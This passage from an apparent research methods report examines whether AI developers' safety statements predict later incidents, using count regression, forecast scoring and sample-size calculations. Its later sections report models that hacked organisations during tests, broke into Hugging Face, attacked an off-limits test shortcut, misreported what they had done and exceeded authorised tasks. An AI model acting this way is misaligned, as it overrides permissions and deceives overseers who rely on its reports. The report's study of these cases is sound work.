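- Being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other.
- Every incident has the same chance of making a given list.

The third assumption fails badly for the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, because both depend on the press. Suppose 200 incidents occurred, journalists covered 100, and the two databases together recorded 80. Both can draw only on the 100 that were covered, so the calculation would give a total of 100, and the researcher would conclude that 20 incidents were missing when 120 were. Unequal chances of being recorded usually lower the estimate too, since both databases tend to include spectacular incidents and miss dull ones. A capture-recapture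 estimate from news databases is therefore best read as a minimum.

Lists with separate origins would work better. A researcher might pair news stories with complaints that users send to a regulator, or with incidents that outside monitors find in public traces, as the Nightingale Collective did. Even then, the numbers for a single developer may be too small for a reliable estimate. With six incidents on one list, five on the other and three on both, the estimated total is 10. If one of the three matches is wrong, the estimate rises to 15.

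Another approach is to compare news coverage with compulsory reports. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the state's motor-vehicle department, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database. They concluded that statistical models based on media counts were not enough to judge the state of a risk, and that experts had to weigh the counts against their other knowledge. The database's self-driving series contained no incidents in 57% of months.

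If reporting rates can't be estimated, a researcher can still calculate how much they would have to differ between developers to explain a result. Suppose models with reassuring system cards have half as many reported incidents for the same amount of use. If their developers disclosed incidents at half the rate of other developers, that alone would explain the whole difference. The disclosure rates of the two developers at the start of this section differed by a factor of four, which is more than this example requires.

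## Testing whether statements predict incidents

The coded claims and the counted incidents now have to go into one table, with a row for each combination of release and harm category. For 200 releases and the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, that makes 1,400 rows. Three of them might look like this:

| Release | Harm | Developer's statement | Use (million user-months) | Incidents in 12 months |
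|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Malicious use | Warning | 60 | 3 |
| Model A | Privacy and security | Reassurance | 60 | 0 |
| Model B | Malicious use | None | 5 | 0 |

Other columns record the release date, the developer and whatever else the public knew. "None", meaning no statement, needs its own code, because scoring it halfway between warning and reassurance would rule out silence being a worse sign than a warning.

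The result can depend on how broad the harm categories are. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted harms into 24 types, companies had never disclosed the relevant type for 50% of the incidents. The share fell to 42% with the seven broad domains and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. The definition of an incident matters too. The OECD monitor lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Trying several versions and keeping the one with the best result is not a valid test, so researchers have to choose the harm categories and the definition of an incident before they look at the incidents.

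### The count model

The basic formula for each row is:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + baseline terms + β × statement

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Suppose a release has 50 million user-months of use, and similar releases have 0.04 reported incidents per million user-months. The formula gives two expected incidents before accounting for the statement. If the developer made a reassuring statement (coded 1 rather than 0) and β is −0.69, the expected number halves to about one, because *e* to the power −0.69 is about 0.5.

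β measures the proportional difference in reported incidents between releases with the statement and equally used releases with the same public profile. If β is zero, the statement doesn't improve the prediction. Warnings and reassurances should each have their own β, since cheap-talk theory predicts that they won't be equally informative.

Exposure has no coefficient in the formula, so doubling the use doubles the expected incidents. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) treats exposure the same way when testing whether hard braking is an early sign of crashes on a stretch of road. There, exposure is traffic volume multiplied by road length and years of observation. Exposure figures for AI releases are much rougher.

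The baseline terms cover the harm category, the developer, the release's capability, the kind of access users get, the developer's earlier incidents and the date. Developer terms matter a lot because a comparison that pools companies is partly a comparison between carmakers and social networks. In the data of Allmendinger and colleagues, Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk type for 93% of its incidents, and Meta for 41%. The researchers checked the effect of pooling by looking only at the 13 companies that had both system failures and harms to society at large. Most of the gap in prior disclosure between the two kinds of harm remained, at 52 percentage points compared with 61 overall.

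If the model includes a separate term for every developer, a developer that says the same thing about every release contributes nothing to the estimate of β, because its statements don't vary. A common compromise, partial pooling, treats the developers' own incident rates as draws from one distribution and pulls the estimates for developers with few releases towards the average.

Whatever terms the regression includes, its outcome is still *reported* incidents. Abraham and colleagues fitted a similar regression to self-driving incidents and found that the monthly count rose by a factor of 1.44 about every 37 months, which they attribute mainly to wider deployment and better reporting. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions in California's mandatory records dropped to almost zero, but incidents in the AI Incident Database rose because press coverage increased.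 Over 85 months, monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. A test that relies on press reports could therefore miss a real link between statements and incidents.

### Incidents that come in bunches

The simplest version of the count model is Poisson regression, which assumes that incidents happen independently, so that the variance of the counts equals their mean. AI incidents may well not be independent, since users can copy a jailbreak that someone else published, and journalists can go looking for more incidents after one story about a chatbot. *Modeling Count Outcomes from HIV Risk Reduction Interventions* describes the same problem with repeated risky behaviour by one person.

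When the variance exceeds the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion, Poisson regression makes β look more certain than it is. Negative binomial regression adds a parameter, α, for the bunching:

variance = mean + α × mean²

If the mean is two incidents and α is 0.5, the variance is four, twice what Poisson regression assumes. To choose between Poisson and negative binomial regression, a researcher can fit the Poisson model and calculate its Pearson dispersion, which measures how far the counts scatter around their expected values. *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* treats a value above 1 as a sign of possible overdispersion.

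How far the variance of incident counts exceeds the mean can depend on how the researcher counts incidents. Abraham and colleagues report variances 12 to 14 times the mean in one analysis, which would make Poisson standard errors about 3.5 times too small. When they counted self-driving incidents by the month they happened rather than the month of the report, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and a negative binomial model fitted hardly any better than a Poisson model.

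Time to the first incident is a better outcome than a count of incidents when the first incident changes what follows. For example, the developer may patch or withdraw the model, or reporters may start watching it closely. The usual method is Cox proportional hazards regression, as *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* notes for medical studies. It estimates how much a statement raises or lowers the chance of a first incident at any moment, among releases that haven't had one yet. If a developer retires a model after four months without an incident, the model contributes four months of data and then leaves the comparison. Measuring time in units of use instead of days keeps popular models from looking more dangerous merely because heavy use brings their first incident sooner. The method ignores every later incident, so a release with one incident can look the same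 as a release with forty.

### Does the statement improve the forecast?

Even a β that is clearly different from zero doesn't show that reading system cards helps anyone forecast. A regression always finds some pattern in the releases used to fit it, and part of that pattern is luck. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* warns that judging a forecast on the data used to build it is likely to give "drastically overoptimistic results". The central test therefore uses later releases:

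1. Take the releases up to a cutoff date, such as the end of 2024, and only those incidents that were public by then.
2. Fit a regression with the baseline terms alone.
3. Fit a second regression with the same terms plus the statement.
4. Use both to forecast incidents for the releases of the next six months.
5. Move the cutoff forward by six months and repeat.

If the second set of forecasts is reliably better, the statements carry information that the public didn't already have. *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance* used this expanding-window design to test whether atmospheric pressure helps predict attendance at psychiatric day care. Its baseline regression used the day of the week and earlier attendance, and the second regression added only the pressure reading.

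Splitting the releases at random into fitting and testing halves, though easier, would use later releases to forecast earlier ones, which nobody could have done at the time. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* rejects random splits as "a weak and inefficient design" and accepts splits by date. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* regards even a split by date as weak validation. It is weak for AI releases because the later ones mostly come from the same companies as the earlier ones. Testing the regressions on developers whose releases were not used to fit them would be more demanding.

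The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. In work collected in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Schuit and colleagues measured in three ways how much a blood test improves a forecast of deep-vein thrombosis, and the results differed. One method added the test to an existing formula, and another also re-estimated the formula. If an AI researcher added safety statements to an outdated baseline without re-estimating it, some of the improvement attributed to the statements could come from correcting the baseline's errors. Researchers should therefore re-estimate every shared term in both regressions, with and without the statements.

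Nobody knows on launch day how many people will use an AI model, but the count model requires that number. A researcher can use the actual figure in both regressions once it is known, which makes the test fair but means that neither regression is a forecast someone could have issued at launch. The day-care study had the same difficulty, because a day's average pressure isn't known until the day is over. Repeating the test with the usage predicted at launch would show whether the result holds for real forecasts.

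### Scoring the forecasts

To compare the two sets of forecasts, the researcher converts each expected count into the chance of at least one incident (under the Poisson assumption, 0.22 expected incidents means a chance of about 20%) and scores it with two standard measures, the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast chance and the outcome, which is 1 for an incident and 0 for none. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

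Suppose the baseline forecast gives each of two releases a 20% chance of an incident. Adding the statements changes the forecasts to 10% and 30%, and only the second release has an incident.

| Outcome | Forecast without statement | Log score | Brier score | Forecast with statement | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 20% | 0.22 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Incident | 20% | 1.61 | 0.64 | 30% | 1.20 | 0.49 |

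The average log score falls from 0.92 to 0.65 and the average Brier score from 0.34 to 0.25, so the statements helped.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by giving the probability they believe. Counting correct guesses lacks this property. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a count can't distinguish two forecasts on the same side of 50%. In the 200 invented releases from the start of this report, the incident rate was 12.5% after a "low risk" rating and 31.25% otherwise. Both rates are below 50%, so the best guess is always "no incident". That guess is right 80% of the time with or without the ratings, so the count would not show that the ratings help predict incidents.

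On the same 200 releases, forecasting 20% for every release gives a Brier score of 0.160 and a log score of 0.500. Using the ratings lowers these to 0.152 and 0.474. The gains are only about 5%, despite a likelihood ratio of 1.75, because most of the score comes from luck that no statement could remove. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, adding up a forecaster's log scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities given to everything that happened, which makes the log score more intuitive. Over the 200 releases, the forecasts that used the ratings gave the actual outcomes a joint probability about 180 times as high as the 20% forecasts did.

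The gain disappears once the baseline includes whether each of those releases could operate a computer. The Brier score is then 0.136 with or without the ratings.

Researchers should choose the main score in advance, because proper scores can disagree. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites work in which three proper scores ranked the same forecasts differently. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. When an incident follows a 1% forecast instead of a 10% one, the log score doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Public forecasting sites also differ, with Good Judgement Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The log score seems the better main choice for safety statements, because outsiders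 most need to know when an incident was wrongly called "almost impossible".

### Calibration

A few statements contain probabilities or rates, such as the forecasts of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. We can also test these for calibration. If a developer's forecasts are well calibrated, about 10% of the events it gave a 10% chance will happen. If a developer gave 50 releases each a 10% chance of an incident and 12 of them had one, it was probably understating the risk, because accurate forecasts would produce 12 or more incidents only about 0.3% of the time.

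*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* recommends checking both calibration and discrimination, the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. If a developer gives every release the industry's average incident rate, its forecasts may be perfectly calibrated but won't help readers tell one release from another. A badly calibrated developer that always states half the true risk would be more useful, because readers could double its figures.

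Most developers describe risk in words, and we can't check whether "low" is calibrated until someone attaches a number to it. The regression does this after the fact by estimating the incident rate that has followed "low" so far. Forecasters can then use that rate, though they can't infer from it what the developer meant.

### How many releases a test needs

Suppose releases with reassuring statements have a 10% chance of an incident and the rest have a 20% chance. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of releases needed in each group is:

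n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and 0.15 is the average of the two rates. The total is 398 releases, or 199 per group. Detecting a larger difference, 10% versus 30%, would take only 62 releases per group. Detecting a difference between 1% and 2%, which is closer to the rates for serious harms, would take about 2,318 per group.

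The formula assumes that every release is an independent piece of evidence, and releases from one developer are not. They share staff, training methods, safeguards and a policy on disclosing incidents. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With *m* releases per developer, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

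design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 20 releases per developer and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the required sample from 199 releases per group to about 577.

| ρ | Design effect | Releases per group | Developers needed, with 20 releases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 199 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 237 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 388 | 39 |
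| 0.1 | 2.9 | 577 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 955 | 96 |

Nobody appears to have estimated ρ for AI incidents. In other fields, most values lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. The formula assumes clusters of equal size, according to *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials*. AI developers differ greatly in size, so the true requirement is probably higher.

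The figure of 577 is too high if developers vary their statements between releases, because the design effect applies in full only when each developer says the same thing about all its releases. If every developer reassured readers about half its releases and warned them about the other half, the researcher could compare releases within each company, the shared traits would cancel out, and about 180 per group would be enough. Real statements seem closer to being uniform within each developer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that safety wording varied much more with the developer than with the model's popularity or technical traits. Safety terms were frequent in cards from Meta and Google and sparse in those for Alibaba's Qwen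 models.

If all 200 invented releases were independent, a gap as large as the one between 12.5% and 31.25% would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. If they instead came from ten developers with 20 releases each, six of which always said "low risk" and four of which never did, a ρ of 0.1 would raise that chance to about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The researcher also needs more releases when public knowledge explains some of the variation in the statements. If it explains half, the researcher needs roughly twice as many releases to detect what the statements add to the prediction.

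A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a developer's last 30 releases had no incidents, the true incident rate could still be near 10%, since a 10% rate would produce 30 clean releases about 4% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the general calculation for safety tests, where each trial is a prompt, and the same arithmetic applies to releases. Thirty clean releases are about 34 times as likely at a 10% incident rate as at 20%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but only about 1.4 times as likely at 1% as at 2%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, and for catastrophes no feasible number of clean releases would be strong evidence.

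The later releases used for scoring need enough incidents of their own. A rule of thumb from medicine, given by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, is at least 100 events and ideally 200. If 15% of releases have an incident, reaching 100 events takes about 670 releases. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulating the planned study gives a more reliable figure. A researcher could generate artificial releases with a plausible ρ and reporting rate, run the whole analysis a thousand times and count how often it finds the link.

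### Ways to enlarge the sample

Collecting more releases from the companies that publish the most adds little information. Nine frontier developers with 20 releases each would supply 180 releases, but with a ρ of 0.1 and uniform statements, these would provide only as much information as 62 independent ones. With 100 releases each, the 900 releases would be equivalent to 83. The equivalent number could never exceed 90, which is nine divided by 0.1, however many models the developers released. Incidents are also concentrated among a few companies, and five account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings.

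**Smaller developers** are more valuable, because each one adds a new cluster. But their models have fewer users and attract fewer reporters, so most will have no recorded incidents, however safe or unsafe they are. Smaller developers may also publish only a paragraph about safety where a frontier developer writes 200 pages. A researcher who includes small developers should check whether β is similar for large and small companies before reporting a single β for both.

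There are thousands of **open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, but few have usable safety statements. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific text, often only a general disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content". Most of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues collected were unfilled templates. Nobody monitors how people use a downloaded model, users can remove its safeguards, and incident reports will rarely name it. Many open-weight releases are also modified copies of one another, so they belong to the same cluster even when their developers have no connection.

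**Rows for each claim or harm** make the table longer but add no incidents. Like the claims that Mahule graded, many of these rows come from the same document, and treating them as independent can greatly understate uncertainty even when they are only slightly correlated. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with 1,000 observations per cluster and a correlation of just 0.01, the true standard error is about 3.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Harm rows do allow a comparison within a single release. If a developer warned about fraud and gave assurances about privacy, the researcher can see which harm followed, and the model's popularity can't explain the difference. Releases with no incidents of any kind contribute nothing to this comparison, and it is biased if the press covers fraud more readily than privacy leaks.

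Pooling several years of data adds more releases from more companies, but safety statements and incident reporting both change over time. Suppose developers warned about 20 of 100 releases in 2023, when 10% had incidents, and 60 of 100 in 2025, when 25% did. Even if the incident rate within each year was the same with or without a warning, the pooled data would show incidents after 21% of the warned releases and 15% of the others. Including release date in the regression removes this false link. It doesn't correct for changes in what the words in the statements mean, so Anthropic's ratings from before and after February 2026 may need separate coefficients.

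A study that needs 58 developers will have to include smaller companies and several years of releases, which will make its data somewhat less comparable. A study of frontier developers alone can still estimate β, but the range around the estimate will be wide, so finding no significant link would be very weak evidence that no link exists.

### Rare incidents, many tests and preregistration

Ordinary regression can fail when there are few incidents. If none of 20 releases with a reassuring statement had an incident and three of 20 others did, the best-fitting β is minus infinity. Firth's correction, a form of penalised regression, prevents this. In a simple two-by-two table it amounts to adding half a release to each cell, which gives odds of an incident about 0.12 times as high for releases with a reassuring statement as for the others. But the range around that estimate runs from roughly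 0.006 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with either much lower or higher odds, and only more incidents can make the estimate precise.

A shortage of incidents also limits how many baseline terms the regression can support. *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* warns that letting software pick the terms that look significant tends to produce regressions that fit the existing data but fail on new cases. It is safer to choose a short list of terms on substantive grounds and use penalties that shrink weak terms towards zero.

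The design also makes it easy to find something by chance. Seven types of claim and seven harms make 49 possible tests. If no statement predicted anything and the tests were independent, there would still be a 92% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Abraham and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, had changed the reporting of self-driving incidents. None of the 17 results remained significant after they applied a false-discovery correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. For safety statements, the cleanest approach is to name one main test in advance and apply such a correction to all the others.

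Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results. Kaur notes that medicine came to require it, along with adequate sample sizes, after drugs such as thalidomide had passed small trials that found no harm. A study of past AI releases is harder to preregister honestly, because the researchers, like the coders, probably already know which models made the news. The test would be most convincing if researchers registered the regressions now and scored them on future releases. OpenAI has already preregistered a forecast, although of misbehaviour rather than incidents.

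### A protocol

Researchers can test whether statements predict incidents by checking whether adding the statements to a regression improves its forecasts. They should register the whole plan publicly before linking any statement to any incident. The sample should include every release by at least 60 developers over three years, even releases without a safety document, and researchers should save what each developer had published by release day. Two people who don't know the incident record should code each release as a warning, a reassurance or no statement for each of the seven harm domains. Researchers should count one incident per release, cause and continuous episode if it happened within 12 months of release, wait another six months for late reports, and use only incidents that name the model in the main analysis. The first regression should be a negative binomial with log exposure,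 harm domain, release date, capability, kind of access, the developer's earlier incidents in that domain and a partially pooled developer term. The second should add the coded statements. Researchers should fit both to the first year's releases, forecast incidents for the next six months' releases, then move the cutoff forward and repeat to the end, using only incidents that were public at each cutoff. They should convert the forecasts to the chance of at least one incident, compare the two regressions' average log scores, and resample whole developers rather than single releases to get a 95% interval for the difference. They should conclude that the statements predict incidents only if the whole interval shows an improvement. Secondary results should cover the Brier score, calibration, serious incidents alone, inferred as well as named models, and high and low usage estimates. If fewer than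 100 of the forecast releases have an incident, researchers should publish the study as a pilot and give the smallest effect it could have detected.

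## Other explanations for a correlation

If a study using this protocol finds that releases with warnings go on to have more reported incidents, the reason may be that developers saw a danger and reported it truthfully. Six other processes can also produce such a correlation or hide a real one, and the baseline terms in the regression account for only some of them. Four of the six usually make statements look more predictive than they are. The other two, effective safeguards and cancelled releases, can make good warnings look useless.

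### Capable models get longer cards and have more incidents

A more capable model can do more dangerous things, so its developer has more to test and warn about. People also give such a model harder jobs and wider access to files and accounts, which creates more chances for an incident. Warnings will then correlate with incidents even if outsiders could have guessed the developer's test results from the model's benchmark scores.

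Whether a developer publishes a system card can also depend on the model's capability. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, a spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). If other developers follow the same rule, comparing releases with and without cards will mostly mean comparing strong models with weak ones. Releases without cards would then appear safer, which could hide the opposite pattern that the theory of verifiable disclosure predicts.

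The regression includes terms for capability and access to remove this link, but benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly, so some of the link will remain. One check is to replace a crude measure of capability with a finer one. If the estimated effect of warnings shrinks a lot, an even better measure might remove the rest.

### Open developers disclose more before and after release

A company that publishes unfavorable test results is probably also more willing to disclose incidents. Suppose five open developers and five secretive ones each release 20 models, and 25% of each group's models have an incident. The open developers issue warnings for 60 of their 100 models and disclose 80% of their incidents. The secretive developers issue warnings for 20 of their 100 models and disclose 20% of their incidents. Warnings would then correlate with reported incidents across all 200 models,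 even if they were unrelated to incidents and disclosure within each group.

| Developers | Warned releases | Reported incidents | Other releases | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| Secretive | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 80 | 13 | 120 | 12 |

Overall, 16% of the warned releases have a reported incident, compared with 10% of the others, and openness accounts for the whole difference. If open developers instead published more reassurances, the bias would reverse, and reassurances would appear to predict incidents.

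Incidents can come to light in different ways. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. All of these incidents happened during tests, so they wouldn't count as outcomes of a release. But a company that discloses a test incident only when a journalist asks may well treat incidents after a release the same way.

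### Warnings attract people who look for incidents

A developer that warns about hacking tells security researchers what to try and journalists what to ask about. They may then find incidents that would have gone unnoticed in an equally dangerous model whose pre-release statement had milder warnings. Epidemiologists call this detection bias. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, give the example of a study in which people who started taking statins had more diagnoses of diabetes than people who didn't. The drug may have raised their risk, but they may also have seen doctors more often and so been tested more often for diabetes, which can go unnoticed without a test.

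Developers also look harder for problems in models they rate as risky. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and introduced monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools. OpenAI may therefore notice behaviour in Astra that it would have missed in an older model.

Studies of drug warnings differ on how much a warning increases reports. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, compared real alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration with sham alerts for 100 drugs. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. This is stronger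 evidence than the French figure because the sham alerts show how often reports rise without a real alert. The finding may not apply to AI, because someone who breaks a famous model's safeguards can build a reputation by doing so, whereas a doctor gains little by reporting a side effect.

News coverage can also follow a striking claim quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a story that presented the post as a study. In their regression for deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues include Google searches for the term as a measure of public attention. Researchers could do the same for AI models, but they should use searches from before each incident, because incidents also cause searches.

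Comparing severe incidents with minor ones is another way to check for detection bias. Núñez and Matthews rank deaths as the outcomes least prone to this bias and complaints such as headaches as the most prone. If warnings predict minor incidents but not serious ones, extra attention is a likely reason.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this can make a prediction either wrong or self-fulfilling. A safety warning that attracts testers is partly self-fulfilling, at least in the incident reports, because more testing can lead to more reports. A warning that leads a developer to add safeguards or restrict access can prevent the incidents it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that Oskar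 Morgenstern saw a similar problem in economics in 1928, when he argued that accurate forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can prevent it from coming true.

Suppose developers release 200 models and correctly warn about the 100 most dangerous. Without safeguards, 40 of the models with warnings and 10 of the others would have an incident. The developers add a safeguard to every model with a warning, and it prevents 70% of the incidents those models would have had.

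| Developer's statement | Releases | Incidents without the safeguard | Incidents with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 | 40 | 12 |
| No warning | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The safeguard lowered the correlation between warnings and incidents from 0.35 to 0.03. With the safeguard in place, a warning should raise a reader's estimate of the odds of an incident by only 10%, instead of doubling it. Yet every warning was correct, and the safeguard prevented 28 incidents. If it had prevented 90% of the incidents that warned models would otherwise have had, only four of those models would have had one, and a warning would have looked like a sign of safety.

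A safeguard narrowed the gap between two models in OpenAI's tests of how models behave in realistic workplace software. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate went from about 5.5 times Astra's to about 2.7 times. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But customers get the policy by default, so a researcher who studied only their incidents would see the smaller difference.

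Restrictions on hacking may hide more of a model's ability. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and admitted the newer model is less useful for permitted cybersecurity work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Most customers therefore have a model that is better at hacking than its predecessor but less likely to help with it.

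To test the warning, researchers need to measure something that the safeguards don't change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the Critical rating as a claim about what GPT-6 Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so the absence of incidents among ordinary users doesn't contradict it. Independent tests without the safeguards would be a fairer check, as would the number of harmful attempts that the safeguards block, if developers published it. Researchers could also compare customers with different levels of access. OpenAI reported some of Astra's hacking results for an access level called Daybreak Blue, which has fewer restrictions than the default. The comparison would be imperfect because people who get special access are probably more skilled, and more trustworthy, than the average customer.

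### Models that never come out

A developer that judges a model too risky may cancel it. The model is then missing from the table because it was never released, even though it may have had the worst test results. Suppose that, without the safeguard, 16 of 20 especially dangerous models among the 100 warned models in the example would have had an incident. If their developers cancel those 20, the other 80 have 24 incidents, and the incident rate after a warning falls from 40% to 30%. Warnings then look less predictive because developers acted on the most serious ones.

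GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a model held back over safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Nobody can know how many incidents it would have caused among customers.

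OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In system card passages quoted by Zvi, OpenAI admits that GPT-6.2 omits known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra does. One of GPT-6.1's faults was similar, so OpenAI evidently tolerates some amount of this behavior. If the company published results from the same tests for GPT-6.1, outsiders could see roughly how bad a result has to be to stop a release.

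Cancellations can also distort the comparison among the models that are released. A developer might require unusually strong safeguards before releasing a model with alarming test results, but not before releasing one with good results. The released models with the worst warnings would then tend to have the strongest safeguards.

OpenAI announced this cancellation, but a company can shelve a model without telling anyone. A register could reveal this selection if developers entered each frontier model when they started safety testing and later recorded whether they released, changed or cancelled it. Until one exists, researchers can calculate how many cancelled models it would take to change their result, and what share of those models would have had to cause incidents.

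### Statements written after an incident

A developer can appear to predict an incident it already knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking problems in a test. OpenAI then tightened its controls and built a new test for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out on 3 September. The new test gives a model very hard hacking problems and includes a shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure that the model is supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, compared with none for Astra.

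OpenAI says it didn't create training exercises to target this test, although its training penalised cheating in general. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, still suspected the company of "papering over specific problems", according to the newsletter Transformer. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, which gives some support to Greenblatt's suspicion, but they measure different behaviour, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

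The direction of the bias depends on whether the developer fixes the known flaw. If the flaw persists and causes another incident, a warning about it will seem predictive, even though anyone who followed the news could have given it. If the developer fixes the flaw, a reassuring test result may be accurate but of little use for predicting the next incident, which will probably have a different cause.

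Sorting incidents by publication date can also put them on the wrong side of a safety statement. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Australian health statistics, but Australia's prime minister didn't reveal this until 24 September. The Astra card came out between those dates, 11 weeks after the incident, so a researcher using publication dates would place the incident after the card. OpenAI also revised the card on 9 September to add that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

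Using event dates and release-day documents corrects the timing errors. The baseline already includes the developer's earlier incidents, so a statement counts only for the predictive value it adds to them. Incidents that the developer knew about but hadn't disclosed are harder to account for, because they can be identified only if the developer later publishes the date it discovered them.

### What five research designs leave unexplained

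Each of these designs removes or detects some of the rival explanations:

| Design | Deals with | Leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models from one developer | Lasting differences in openness | Capability, extra attention, safeguards, cancelled releases, earlier knowledge |
| Compare harms within one model | Overall capability and openness | Extra attention, safeguards, cancelled releases, earlier knowledge |
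| Count only incidents found by outsiders | Developers' choices about disclosure | Capability, extra attention, safeguards, cancelled releases, earlier knowledge |
| Use unmentioned harms as a control | Detects openness, overall capability and general attention | Safeguards, cancelled releases, earlier knowledge |
| Study a change in reporting law | Differences in openness | Capability, extra attention, safeguards, cancelled releases, earlier knowledge |

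Comparing models from one developer works only if the developer's openness stays the same. OpenAI's openness changed with its reporting framework of September 2026, so its releases do not meet this condition. A developer's newer models are also usually more capable, so the regression still needs to control for capability.

Comparing **harms within one model** is stronger, because the developer is the same and the users are roughly the same. If GPT-6 Astra has more hacking incidents than privacy incidents, relative to what is normal for such models, its overall popularity can't be the reason. But the model may be especially good at hacking, which was already public knowledge from the benchmarks. The warning may also have attracted hackers, and OpenAI aimed its strongest safeguards at hacking.

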